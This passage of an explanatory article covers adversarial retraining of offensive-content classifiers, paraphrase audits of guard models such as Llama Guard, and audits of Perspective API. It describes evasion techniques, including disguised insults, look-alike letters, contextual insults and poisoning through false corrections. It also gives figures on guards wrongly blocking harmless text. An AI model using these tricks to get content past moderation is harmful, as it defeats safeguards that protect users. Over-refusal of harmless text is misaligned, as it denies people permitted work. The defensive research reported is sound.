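The workers' scores are better evidence that retraining helped against new attacks. Workers averaged 4.56 points out of 5 against the original classifier, 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. The share of all submitted messages that got through fell from 74% to 31% and then to 18% over the same rounds. But workers never attacked the control, so it is unclear how far ordinary data alone would have lowered their scores.

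### The price in false alarms

F1 on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0. The control, which was trained on new data that did not come from attacks, lost only about one point, so most of the loss came from training on attacks.

The loss was entirely in precision, which fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. For a set of Wikipedia comments that includes 1,000 offensive ones, those figures imply:

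| Classifier | Offensive comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 815 | 141 |
| Control | 820 | 178 |
| After round 3 | 861 | 346 |

The final classifier catches 46 more offensive comments than the original and wrongly flags 205 more harmless ones. The extra false flags probably arose because workers were asked only for offensive messages that the classifier would miss, not for harmless ones that it would flag, and because the friendly chat used as safe training text contained few hard cases. The researchers also adjusted the final classifier's decision threshold to suit the adversarial messages. Raising it might prevent some of the false flags, but would let more attacks through.

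False alarms also explain a small drop in F1 that looks like forgetting. Between the second and third retraining, F1 fell from 79.0 to 78.2 on the first round's attacks and from 64.4 to 62.1 on the second round's. But the classifier went from catching 81 of the first round's 100 test messages to catching 86, and from 57 of the second round's to 59.

### How the attacks changed

As the classifier improved, workers had to find other ways to be offensive.

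| Messages | Contain profanity | Contain the word "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 18.2% | 2.8% |
| Round 1 | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| Round 2 | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Round 3 | 1.2% | 9.8% |

Dinan and colleagues also had people read 100 messages from the control and 100 from round 1. Figurative language, such as calling people snakes in the grass, appeared in 11% of the control messages and 19% of the attacks. Messages that required world knowledge, for example that many cultures find eating cats offensive, rose from 8% to 14%. Chance could explain either difference in samples this small, but it is a less likely explanation for the rise in negation, from 12% to 23%.

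The researchers then changed the task by showing workers part of a conversation and asking them to add an offensive reply, while the classifier still read only the reply. Three rounds with single messages had given the classifier little protection against replies that are harmless by themselves but insulting in context, so the workers' average score went back up to 2.89. For example, after one speaker said that they cooked sometimes but preferred reading, a worker answered "reading the menu doesnt count".

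More training data of the same kind would not have been enough, because the classifier needed to see the conversation. When the researchers retrained it on the new attacks, it scored 59.0 without the conversation and 66.4 with it.

### Attacks in both directions

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four larger rounds on a hate speech classifier, with about 10,000 texts in each. Their 20 trained annotators looked for false alarms as well as misses. From the second round on, half the texts were contrast pairs, in which an annotator changed an existing text just enough to reverse its correct label. For example, replacing "black people" with "the local council" can turn hate speech into an ordinary complaint.

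The researchers also kept the attempts that failed to fool the classifier, so the attacked version doesn't automatically score zero on the resulting test set. The table shows how often annotators fooled each version and its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores on hateful and harmless texts. No version had trained on texts from round 4.

| Version attacked in | Texts that fooled it | Macro F1 on round 1 texts | Macro F1 on round 4 texts |
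|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 60.9 |
| Round 2 | 34.3% | 90.2 | 60.9 |
| Round 3 | 27.8% | 91.4 | 74.8 |
| Round 4 | 27.7% | 92.0 | 76.0 |

The first retraining doubled the score on round 1 texts but did not change the score on round 4 texts. The second retraining, which added the contrast pairs and a wider range of attacks, produced the large gain on round 4.

The share of texts that fooled the classifier barely changed between the last two rounds, but the annotators had become more skilled. For round 4, they also studied hateful forums about a particular group before writing. The classifier may therefore have improved a little while the attacks got harder. But its score on round 4 texts rose by only 1.2 points, about as much as scores varied when the researchers repeated the training.

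### How many rounds it takes

Attack data can at first be worse for training than ordinary data. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection for an inference task. To make this feasible, they had crowdworkers write statements about only ten paragraphs. One group wrote statements with no model to beat, another attacked a fixed model, and a third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

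The researchers tested the resulting models on about 1,000 statements that experts had written without trying to fool any model. The model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate for the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing target made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on attacks against a fixed target also ended up more accurate than the one trained on ordinary data, but by a smaller margin.

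This fits Wallace and colleagues' report that the earlier *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), which covered a single round, found that adversarial data improved accuracy on adversarial test sets but not on others. The Facebook figures fit too, since the control scored 88.0 on ordinary offensive messages and the final adversarial classifier scored 83.7. A developer who can run only one or two rounds should probably collect ordinary examples as well. The crossover after four rounds is specific to ten paragraphs and could come much later for a classifier that has to handle any topic.

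### Imitating human attackers

Human attacks are expensive, so Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, 2023) trained a language model to generate similar ones. In the simpler of their two methods, the model is given a label and the unchanged part of a human attack, and learns to write the rest. For hate speech, where attackers may change any part of the text, it is given the first half of the attack instead. In the second method, a small classifier also steers each word towards the intended label.

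The researchers judged the artificial attacks by whether training on them helped the classifier against later rounds of human attack. On an inference task with three possible labels, training on the steered attacks raised accuracy on the next human round from 32.5% to 43.4%, and on the round after that from 29.4% to 39.9%. The classifier had started out no better than guessing and remained weak after these gains.

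Training on TextFooler's altered texts instead lowered accuracy on the next round to 27.9%. Yet TextFooler had the highest attack success rate. It made the retrained classifier mislabel 98% of the texts the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 88% for the steered attacks. A high success rate shows a weakness in a classifier, but that weakness may have little to do with what human attackers try next.

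The results were weaker for hate speech, where Sinha and colleagues used the data from *Learning from the Worst*. They measured AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. Steered attacks based on round 2 raised AUC from 0.78 to 0.80 on round 3 and from 0.77 to 0.79 on round 4. Both gains are about the size of the standard error, so they may be due to chance.

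Imitation also requires enough human attacks to copy. On the inference task, the simpler method worked with about 1,000 human attacks, the size of one Facebook round, but with 500 or fewer its benefits did not carry over reliably to later rounds. Accuracy on the original inference data fell, as it had at Facebook. Since nobody collected new human attacks on the improved classifiers, the study doesn't show how quickly people would have found new ways to fool them.

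### Checking a repair against its own attack

A repair can look almost perfect if the developer tests it with the same generator that produced the training examples. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) built such a generator for content moderation. It uses metamorphic testing, a software-testing method in which the tester changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output and counts any change in output as an error.

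To find realistic changes, the researchers had people read 2,000 messages from four platforms. They found 121 toxic messages that the writers had apparently disguised, and derived eleven kinds of change from these. Some replace letters with look-alikes, mask a vowel with an asterisk or split a word with a space. Others replace an English word with its Spanish translation or surround the message with harmless sentences. The most effective changes got past Google's moderation service 83.9% of the time and Huawei's 82.5%.

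Wang and colleagues then trained their own BERT classifier on abusive tweets, collected 300 altered texts that fooled it, added them to the training data, and retrained the classifier.

| Change | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| Words in another language | 76.2% | 5.9% |
| Abbreviations | 76.2% | 2.2% |
| Swapped letters | 45.6% | 3.0% |
| Harmless sentences added | 12.0% | 0.0% |

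Accuracy on unaltered tweets fell only from 91.5% to 91.2%. But the second test used the same kinds of change as the first, so it has the same limitation as the 2018 test of retraining on search-and-replace rules.

The 300 added texts were also all toxic, so the classifier could have learned that a strange letter or a Spanish word in an English sentence is itself a sign of abuse. Neither measure would reveal this, because the error rates cover only toxic texts and the accuracy figure only unaltered ones. A developer could check by running harmless tweets through the same generator.

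Kang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity Detection Towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations*, guarded against this shortcut by altering harmless texts in the same way as toxic ones. They used nine kinds of change and trained a separate BERT classifier on each. Half the texts were toxic, so guessing would score 50%. The classifier trained on repeated letters, as in "iddddioot", scored 83.9% on that kind of change and between 50.0% and 50.8% on the other eight.

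Some repairs carried over better to other attacks. The classifier trained on missing letters scored 80.8% on swapped letters and 79.5% on inserted symbols, but it was no better than chance when the text began with an irrelevant self-introduction by an expert.

### Forgetting old attacks

Retraining only on the latest attack can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a classifier loses its ability to recognise old attacks as it learns to recognise new ones. This happens because the training changes the same internal numbers that store what the classifier learned earlier.

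Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *ContiGuard* by training a classifier on the nine kinds of change one after another. Its average accuracy fell from 84.2% after the first to 78.3% after the ninth. A classifier trained on all nine together reached 85.9%. Final accuracy also depended on the order of training, ranging from 74.1% to 80.5% across the four orders they tried.

The Facebook team and the hate speech researchers avoided most of this by retraining on the data from every round so far. In the hate speech project, a classifier trained only on round 1 scored 92.2 on that round's texts and 47.7 on round 3's. Versions trained on the accumulated data scored much more evenly across rounds.

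If keeping everything is impractical, the developer can store a few examples of each old attack and mix them into later training. ContiGuard does this and also trains the new version to represent the stored texts much as the old version did. It also has a language model write notes on what each disguised text probably means, which it gives to the classifier. Its final accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 84.7% without the stored examples and 82.0% without the notes, so the notes contributed more. They require a language-model call for every text, but Kang and colleagues found that the classifier still did well without them on a set of disguised messages written by real users.

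### Planning the next round

The choice of attackers affects both the training and the test. In their second round, Vidgen and colleagues found that the classifier did well on new texts by annotators whose earlier work was in the training data, but substantially worse when they held out some annotators' work entirely. It had evidently learned some of the writers' habits, much as Redwood suspected its classifier had learned the style of tool-edited text. From then on, Vidgen and colleagues took about half of each test set from annotators whose work was not in the training data.

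They also banned template sentences in which only the name of the group changed. Annotators liked these because they could exploit one weakness many times, but the classifier learned them too easily. A developer can apply both lessons by recruiting at least some new attackers for every round and limiting how often anyone may reuse a successful trick.

A published test suite can supplement the developer's own regression test of old failures. Vidgen and colleagues ran every version on HateCheck, described earlier, and accuracy rose from 60% for the first version to 95% for the fourth. HateCheck also showed that the second version had overcorrected. It got 91% of the hateful sentences right but only 67% of the harmless ones, fewer than the first version did. The fourth version got 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones right.

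HateCheck was not fully independent of the training, because some of the annotators' instructions in round 2 targeted weaknesses that it also tests. The researchers found 21 sentences that matched between HateCheck and the annotators' data, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They also point out that a good result shows only that a classifier lacks the particular weaknesses HateCheck tests.

A regression test needs enough examples to detect a change. With 100 messages per round, as at Facebook, a measured catch rate of 59% could mean a true rate from about 49% to 69%. With 400 messages, the range would be about 54% to 64%. The developer should also read the individual messages that the old version caught and the new one misses, since the total can stay steady while the new version gets worse on one kind of attack and better on another. The same fixed set is useful to customers of a moderation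 service whose owner may retrain it without telling them.

The newest adversarial examples are all ones the current classifier got wrong, so it scores zero on them, and they can't be used to tell whether it is better than its predecessor. They become useful when the next version is ready.

Developers also need to track precision and recall on ordinary text, and to compare each version with the original as well as with the previous version. At Facebook, F1 on Wikipedia comments fell by 2.0 points after the first round, another 2.4 after the second and another 0.9 after the third. All three versions would have passed a limit of 2.5 points lost per round, although F1 fell by 5.3 points in total.

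## A paraphrase audit of guard models for language models

A guard model is a classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. It should rate any polite refusal by a chatbot as safe, but one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41. With the usual decision threshold of 0.5, the system would block the second refusal. The word "unsafe" may have lowered the score, much as "Posting" misled the newsgroup classifier.

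*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025), by two Qualcomm researchers, audits six guard models that anyone can download: a smaller and a larger version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. It tests only natural rewording. Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand, so a guard model that passes this audit may still fail against an attacker.

### The label flip rate

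The audit has four steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about social groups.
2. The same model rewords each reply, with instructions to keep the meaning and tone.
3. It then judges whether each rewording means the same as the original, and the researchers discard those that fail.
4. The guard model scores the original reply and every remaining paraphrase.

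The label flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase gets a different label from the original. Because one is enough, the rate grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of n paraphrases has a chance q of flipping the label, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flip is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, the flip rate is 10% for five paraphrases, 26% for fifteen and 45% for thirty. Real paraphrases aren't independent. A reply near the threshold may flip under many rewordings and another under none, so the rate usually grows more slowly. Still, flip rates from two audits are comparable only if both used about the same number of paraphrases.

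Pinneri and Louizos report the rate separately for three bands of the original reply's safety score:

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Ambiguous (between) | Confidently safe (0.75 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
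| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, because a small change in score can cross the threshold. The rates in the confidently unsafe band look much worse, but they are probably based on few replies. The paper doesn't give counts for the bands, but they can be roughly estimated from the percentages. A rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 replies, since a single flip among fewer would give a higher rate. In the unsafe band, the paper's rates of 35.71% and 53.12% match 5 out of 14 and 17 out of 32. Multiples such as 10 out of 28 also fit, but the counts are probably in the tens. If 5 of 14 replies flipped, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 65%.

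All six guards show the same large gap, so the table is good evidence that confidently unsafe verdicts are less stable than confidently safe ones. It does not reliably show which guard is the most stable in the confidently unsafe band.

People also wrote and checked two more sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases, one of refusals and one of agreements. Llama Guard 8B gave every refusal an average score above 0.95 across the prompts. But after at least one prompt, "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" scored 0.99 lower than the standard refusal. A more formal refusal beginning "I cannot engage in harmful discussions" never scored more than 0.04 lower. The user's prompt evidently affected the score, although such guards are instructed to judge only the reply. An operator who gives a chatbot a more casual tone could therefore cause false alarms.

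### Were the paraphrases faithful?

A flip is an error only if the paraphrase kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos checked their language-model judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They report a precision of over 90% on highly similar pairs, but of the pairs that the judge accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% at 4 or more out of 5. At that standard, precision passed 90% only when the researchers kept verdicts in which the judge was at least 98% confident, and the judge then found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

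The filter probably did better in the audit than on the test pairs, because only a quarter of those pairs were equivalent, while most rewordings by a language model presumably are. The judge accepts 57% of equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others, so if 80% of the rewordings keep the meaning, about 4% of the accepted paraphrases would change it. But with fifteen paraphrases per reply, about half of the sets would contain at least one such paraphrase, which is enough to cause a flip.

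In one published paraphrase pair, Llama Guard 8B gave "Don't let anyone in" a score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The first sentence means keeping everyone out, while the second means keeping out only people without authorization, so the change in label may have been correct.

A flip can also be a correction, as when a guard wrongly marks a harmless reply as unsafe and then accepts a paraphrase of it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which measures how guards react when a system adds retrieved documents to their input, separates positive flips (wrong label to right) from negative ones (right to wrong). The flip rate counts both alike because it uses no true labels.

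### Training every paraphrase toward one target

To repair the guards, Pinneri and Louizos trained each one to give all versions of a reply the same score. They compute a shared target p̂ from the guard's own scores p₁ to pₙ and minimise the average distance from it:

(1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This method, called consistency training, needs no human labels. It adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so a single graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory is enough.

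The choice of training target matters a great deal. Suppose a harmful reply has five versions, with invented safety scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.98. The guard correctly labels the first three harmful. The mean is 0.51, so training toward it would make the guard consistently mislabel all five as safe.

The skew-aware target avoids this by checking whether a few unusual scores are stretching the set in one direction. It converts each score to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and calculates:

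skewness = (Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the values a quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. Here they are −1.39 and 2.94, and the median is −0.85, so the skewness is 0.75. A positive skewness means that a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so the method takes the 25th percentile as the target, here 0.20. If a few paraphrases look much less safe than the rest, it takes the 75th percentile. For a roughly symmetric set, it takes the 40th, which leans slightly towards unsafe.

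The table compares the three targets, averaged over the larger and the smaller guards. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a dataset of chatbot replies with human safety labels, and the changes are relative to the untrained guard.

| Target | Larger: flips in ambiguous band | Larger: accuracy | Smaller: flips in ambiguous band | Smaller: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.7% | 3.2% | −1.3% |
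| Median | 30.6% | −0.6% | 12.0% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.8% | 31.7% | +2.4% |

A developer who chose by flip rate alone would pick the mean, which lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos found that the mean raised safety scores, in some guards so much that no reply remained in the confidently unsafe band. The smaller guards also have no reported rate for the confidently safe band, so some of their scores may have gathered in the middle.

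The skew-aware target still depends on the guard being right about most versions of a reply. If a harmful reply scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the target is 0.80, and training makes the guard miss the two versions it used to catch. Without labels, the method has no way to check whether the majority is correct.

### Before and after the repair

With the skew-aware target, the reported average flip rate fell for every guard, and accuracy rose for five of the six.

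| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

These averages are not shares of all replies. Llama Guard 8B's 44.5% is the mean of its three band rates, (50.0 + 83.3 + 0.25) / 3, so a band with perhaps a few dozen replies counts as much as one with more than a thousand. The trained Granite 8B's average is reported as 9.1%, but its separately listed band rates average 5.3%.

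Pinneri and Louizos also divide the replies at the decision threshold, and this gives a different picture. Among replies that Llama Guard 8B labelled unsafe, the flip rate fell from 59.1% to 50.0%. Among those it labelled safe, the rate rose from 0.54% to 1.59%. Since far more replies score safe than unsafe, the total number of flips may have gone up. For an invented set of 2,000 replies, 44 of which score unsafe both before and after training, the rates imply:

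| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flips among 44 unsafe replies | 26 | 22 |
| Flips among 1,956 safe replies | 11 | 31 |
| All flips | 37 | 53 |

The total would fall only if more than about a tenth of the replies scored unsafe. Flips among safe-labelled replies rose for all six guards except Granite 2B.

A likely explanation is that training made the guards stricter. Llama Guard 8B's score for one reply, which discouraged women from studying computer science, fell from 0.94 to 0.44. Lower scores bring more safe replies close to the threshold, where rewording can push them across it. Strictness might also explain much of the gain in accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested guards on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts and found that Llama Guard 3 8B missed 34.5% of the harmful ones and ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%, while both raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of the harmless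 ones.

Pinneri and Louizos take the accuracy gain as evidence that training changed what the guards learned, because recalibrating their scores could not have changed any labels. But moving the decision threshold can also change labels, and they don't compare training with that simpler step.

### Replies in unseen styles

The same language model wrote the training and test paraphrases, so the guards could have learned patterns specific to that model. To test this, Pinneri and Louizos had replies reworded in four styles not used in training: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. They conclude that the gains generalise. The table gives flip rates before and after training.

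| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 58.3% → 37.0% | 84.2% → 74.6% | 6.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 84.9% → 27.3% | 91.3% → 82.3% | 13.3% → 17.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0% → 16.7% | 68.9% → 72.0% | 18.9% → 26.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3% → 16.7% | 88.1% → 78.4% | 49.4% → 30.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3% → 18.2% | 84.4% → 56.0% | 9.7% → 4.0% |
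| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.6% → 25.0% | 90.7% → 56.3% | 11.5% → 10.2% |

The claim holds for ShieldGemma and Granite 2B, which improved in every band, but flips among confidently safe replies rose for both Llama Guards and Granite 8B. If those replies really were harmless, the trained guards would block more of them after a change of style. The confidently safe band matters most in everyday use, because most of a chatbot's replies are presumably harmless.

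Training also lowered the score for "Prevent any unauthorized access" from 0.90 to 0.44, bringing it closer to the score for "Don't let anyone in". The new score is just under the threshold, so Llama Guard 8B now labels a routine security instruction unsafe. Training for consistency can create errors like this when a paraphrase changes the meaning.

### Newer guard models

Two 2026 studies come close to repeating the audit on newer guards. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent may take its next action. They reworded the user's request in six ways, including typing errors, a terse version and a human paraphrase, but left the proposed action unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spaces, then subtracted the resulting flip rate from that of each rewording.

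One model, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when only the spaces changed. Without this placebo control, its instability would have looked like sensitivity to wording. After the placebo effect was subtracted, English rewording moved no general-purpose model by more than 1.4 percentage points. Among purpose-built guards, ShieldAgent moved by 3.5 points and AgentDoG by 1.8.

These figures count each verdict separately, while Pinneri and Louizos count a reply if the verdict changes for any of its paraphrases. The guards in the 2026 study also judged an action that stayed the same while the request was reworded. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts under any English rewording, but it also gave the same 3,660 verdicts when the researchers withheld the request. Its verdicts were stable because it did not use the text that changed, so the result does not show how it would handle a reworded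 reply.

An average can also obscure a large change on a single request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests, most of the open and specialised guards changed more verdicts than they did when the requests were reworded in English. TS-Guard, another specialised guard, changed 9.3% of its verdicts in Turkish, but for one request, about hotels in Paris, the share of steps it blocked rose from 12% to 92%.

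The other study, Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, reworded the judged text itself. It took 150 harmless prompts from datasets that test for excessive caution and ran paraphrases of them through five guards, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. At their default thresholds, the guards rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases. Some of these rejections may match the guard's verdict on the original prompt, because a guard that wrongly rejects a prompt will often reject its paraphrases too. Even so, the range suggests that newer guards still wrongly reject harmless text that sounds dangerous.

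A guard's verdicts can also vary with the wording of its instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that a language model acting as a safety judge classified more replies as harmful when its prompt described it as a "seasoned content safety specialist" than as a "senior AI safety evaluator". When Hu reworded the instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a general model acting as a moderator, its false alarm rate on one set of harmless prompts fell from 97% to 49%. Operators who write their own policy prompts should therefore test paraphrases of those too. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues propose varying the policies during training as a repair for guards that overfit them.

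### Recalibrating a guard

An operator who can't retrain a guard can still correct its confidence. If a guard is well calibrated, then, for example, 90% of the replies it scores around 0.9 are safe. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort replies into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of replies. A bin with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7 has a gap of 0.2.

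*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks and found that the guards tended to be overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a number T that operators fit on labelled examples. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.73 and a score of 0.41 becomes 0.47.

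The table shows the calibration error that Pinneri and Louizos measured with temperature scaling, with consistency training, and with both.

| Guard model | Original | Scaled | Trained | Trained and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Llama Guard 1B | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
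| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |

Training alone reduced the error by about 35% at best, somewhat less than the paper's claim of up to 40%, and increased it for both Granite models. Scaling alone did about as well as training for Llama Guard and better for the other two families. Scaling might have done better still without the temperature limit of 5, which the original Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models all reached. Hu fitted temperatures as high as 9.0 to general models and cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

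Scaling can't make a guard's labels more consistent, however. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, so every reply keeps its label and every flip remains. Pinneri and Louizos prove this, yet they also recommend scaling to improve consistency, because it lowers the flip rates within their bands. ShieldGemma 9B's average rate fell from 29.8% to 1.1%, though no label changed. With T = 5, every score between about 0.004 and 0.996 moves into the ambiguous band, so thousands of stable replies join the unstable ones there and lower the flip rate.

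### Thresholds and human review

Changing the decision threshold usually exchanges one kind of error for another. Punjabi uses paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. This reduced false alarms on harmless content to 11–23%, but the share of deliberate attacks that the guards detected fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. That would be a bad exchange where a single miss does serious harm, which Redwood assumed when it set its very low threshold.

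Operators can also switch to another guard. Hu compares moderators by expected cost:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of texts that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Llama Guard 3 8B had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a miss rate of 34.5%. WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI, had a false-alarm rate of 13.1% and a miss rate of 10.9%. If 5% of texts are harmful (π = 0.05) and both errors are equally bad (λ = 1), the weighted error is 0.063 for Llama Guard and 0.130 for WildGuard. If a miss is ten times worse (λ = 10), the weighted error is 0.218 for Llama Guard and 0.179 for WildGuard, so WildGuard becomes the better choice. WildGuard's true error rates may be higher, since one of the test sets overlaps with its training data.

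Sending uncertain cases to people, as in the test of Jev, works best when the guard's mistakes are mostly among its least confident decisions. After people took over the least confident decisions of several models, including four general ones, Hu measured the error rate on the rest.

| Model | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
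| OLMo 2 7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Human review helped the better models most in relative terms. Llama 3.1 8B still got a third of its decisions wrong after people had taken over half of them, so an operator would do better to replace it than to hire reviewers for it.

Recalibration changes which cases go to human review only if the operator defines "uncertain" by fixed scores. After scaling with T = 5, a rule that sends reviewers every case scored between 0.25 and 0.75 could send them most of the traffic. If the operator instead sends the least confident cases, up to the share that reviewers can handle, they see the same cases before and after scaling.

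## Perspective API under outside audit, 2017 to 2026

Perspective API is a free online service that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Publishers including *The New York Times* built it into their comment systems. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a retrospective that draws on 241 research papers, puts the service's peak traffic at 500 million requests a day.

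Anyone with access could send Perspective API any text and see the score, so researchers tested it repeatedly for almost ten years. Few other classifiers have such a long public record of audits, but Jigsaw kept changing the model behind the service, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Misspellings and negations

Jigsaw opened a demonstration page for its Perspective API on 23 February 2017, according to the University of Washington. Four of the university's researchers attacked it the next day. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine abusive phrases from the page's examples and edited each in two ways. They disguised the insults with typos, dots or spaces, which should have left the score high, and they negated the phrases, which should have lowered it.

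| Phrase | Original score | Disguised | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's stupid and wrong" | 89% | 17% ("stuipd") | 83% |
| "They are stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 11% ("st.upid", "ig.norant") | 84% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is a moron" | 80% | 13% ("mo.ron") | 65% |
| Average of all nine | 85% | 14% | 76% |

Adding a dot inside an insult lowered the toxicity score far more than adding "not" in front of it. The score seems to have depended mainly on whether the model recognised particular words, and little on the rest of the sentence.

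Hosseini and colleagues edited nine phrases by hand, which is too few to estimate an attack success rate. They found that a disguise that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could compile and reuse a dictionary of disguised insults. They doubted that Jigsaw could train the model on every variant of every word, and they warned that a spellchecker might cause more false alarms.

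Jigsaw's project manager welcomed the study in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017). He said that the model could detect only patterns similar to those it had already seen, and that users could submit corrections for Jigsaw to use in training. Hosseini and colleagues had warned that attackers could submit false corrections to teach the model that certain insults are harmless.

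The weakness lasted at least another year and a half. *Google's AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with 'love'* (The Next Web, September 2018) reported that another group had fooled the service with typos, changes to spacing and added harmless words.

### "I am a gay man"

Users also noticed that harmless sentences scored as toxic if they named certain groups. ConceptNet's blog post *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (August 2017) complained that the service had learned prejudices about black people, Mexicans and Islam. Jigsaw replied to such reports in September with a statement, quoted by Fortune (2017), calling Perspective an early-stage technology that would "naturally improve over time".

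Jigsaw had checked its model before release. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that the model did well on its test set and that the team had audited the human labels for mistakes. Neither check could reveal this fault, because the labels were correct but the training data contained too few harmless comments about the groups concerned.

Jigsaw's own researchers published the fullest analysis. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) worked with a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues call this identity-term bias and define it as a model performing better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others.

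They traced it to word counts. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic, and if the training data had the same proportion, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic is:

(3% × 9.6%) / 0.5% = 58%

The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of the term's comments that are toxic |
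|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
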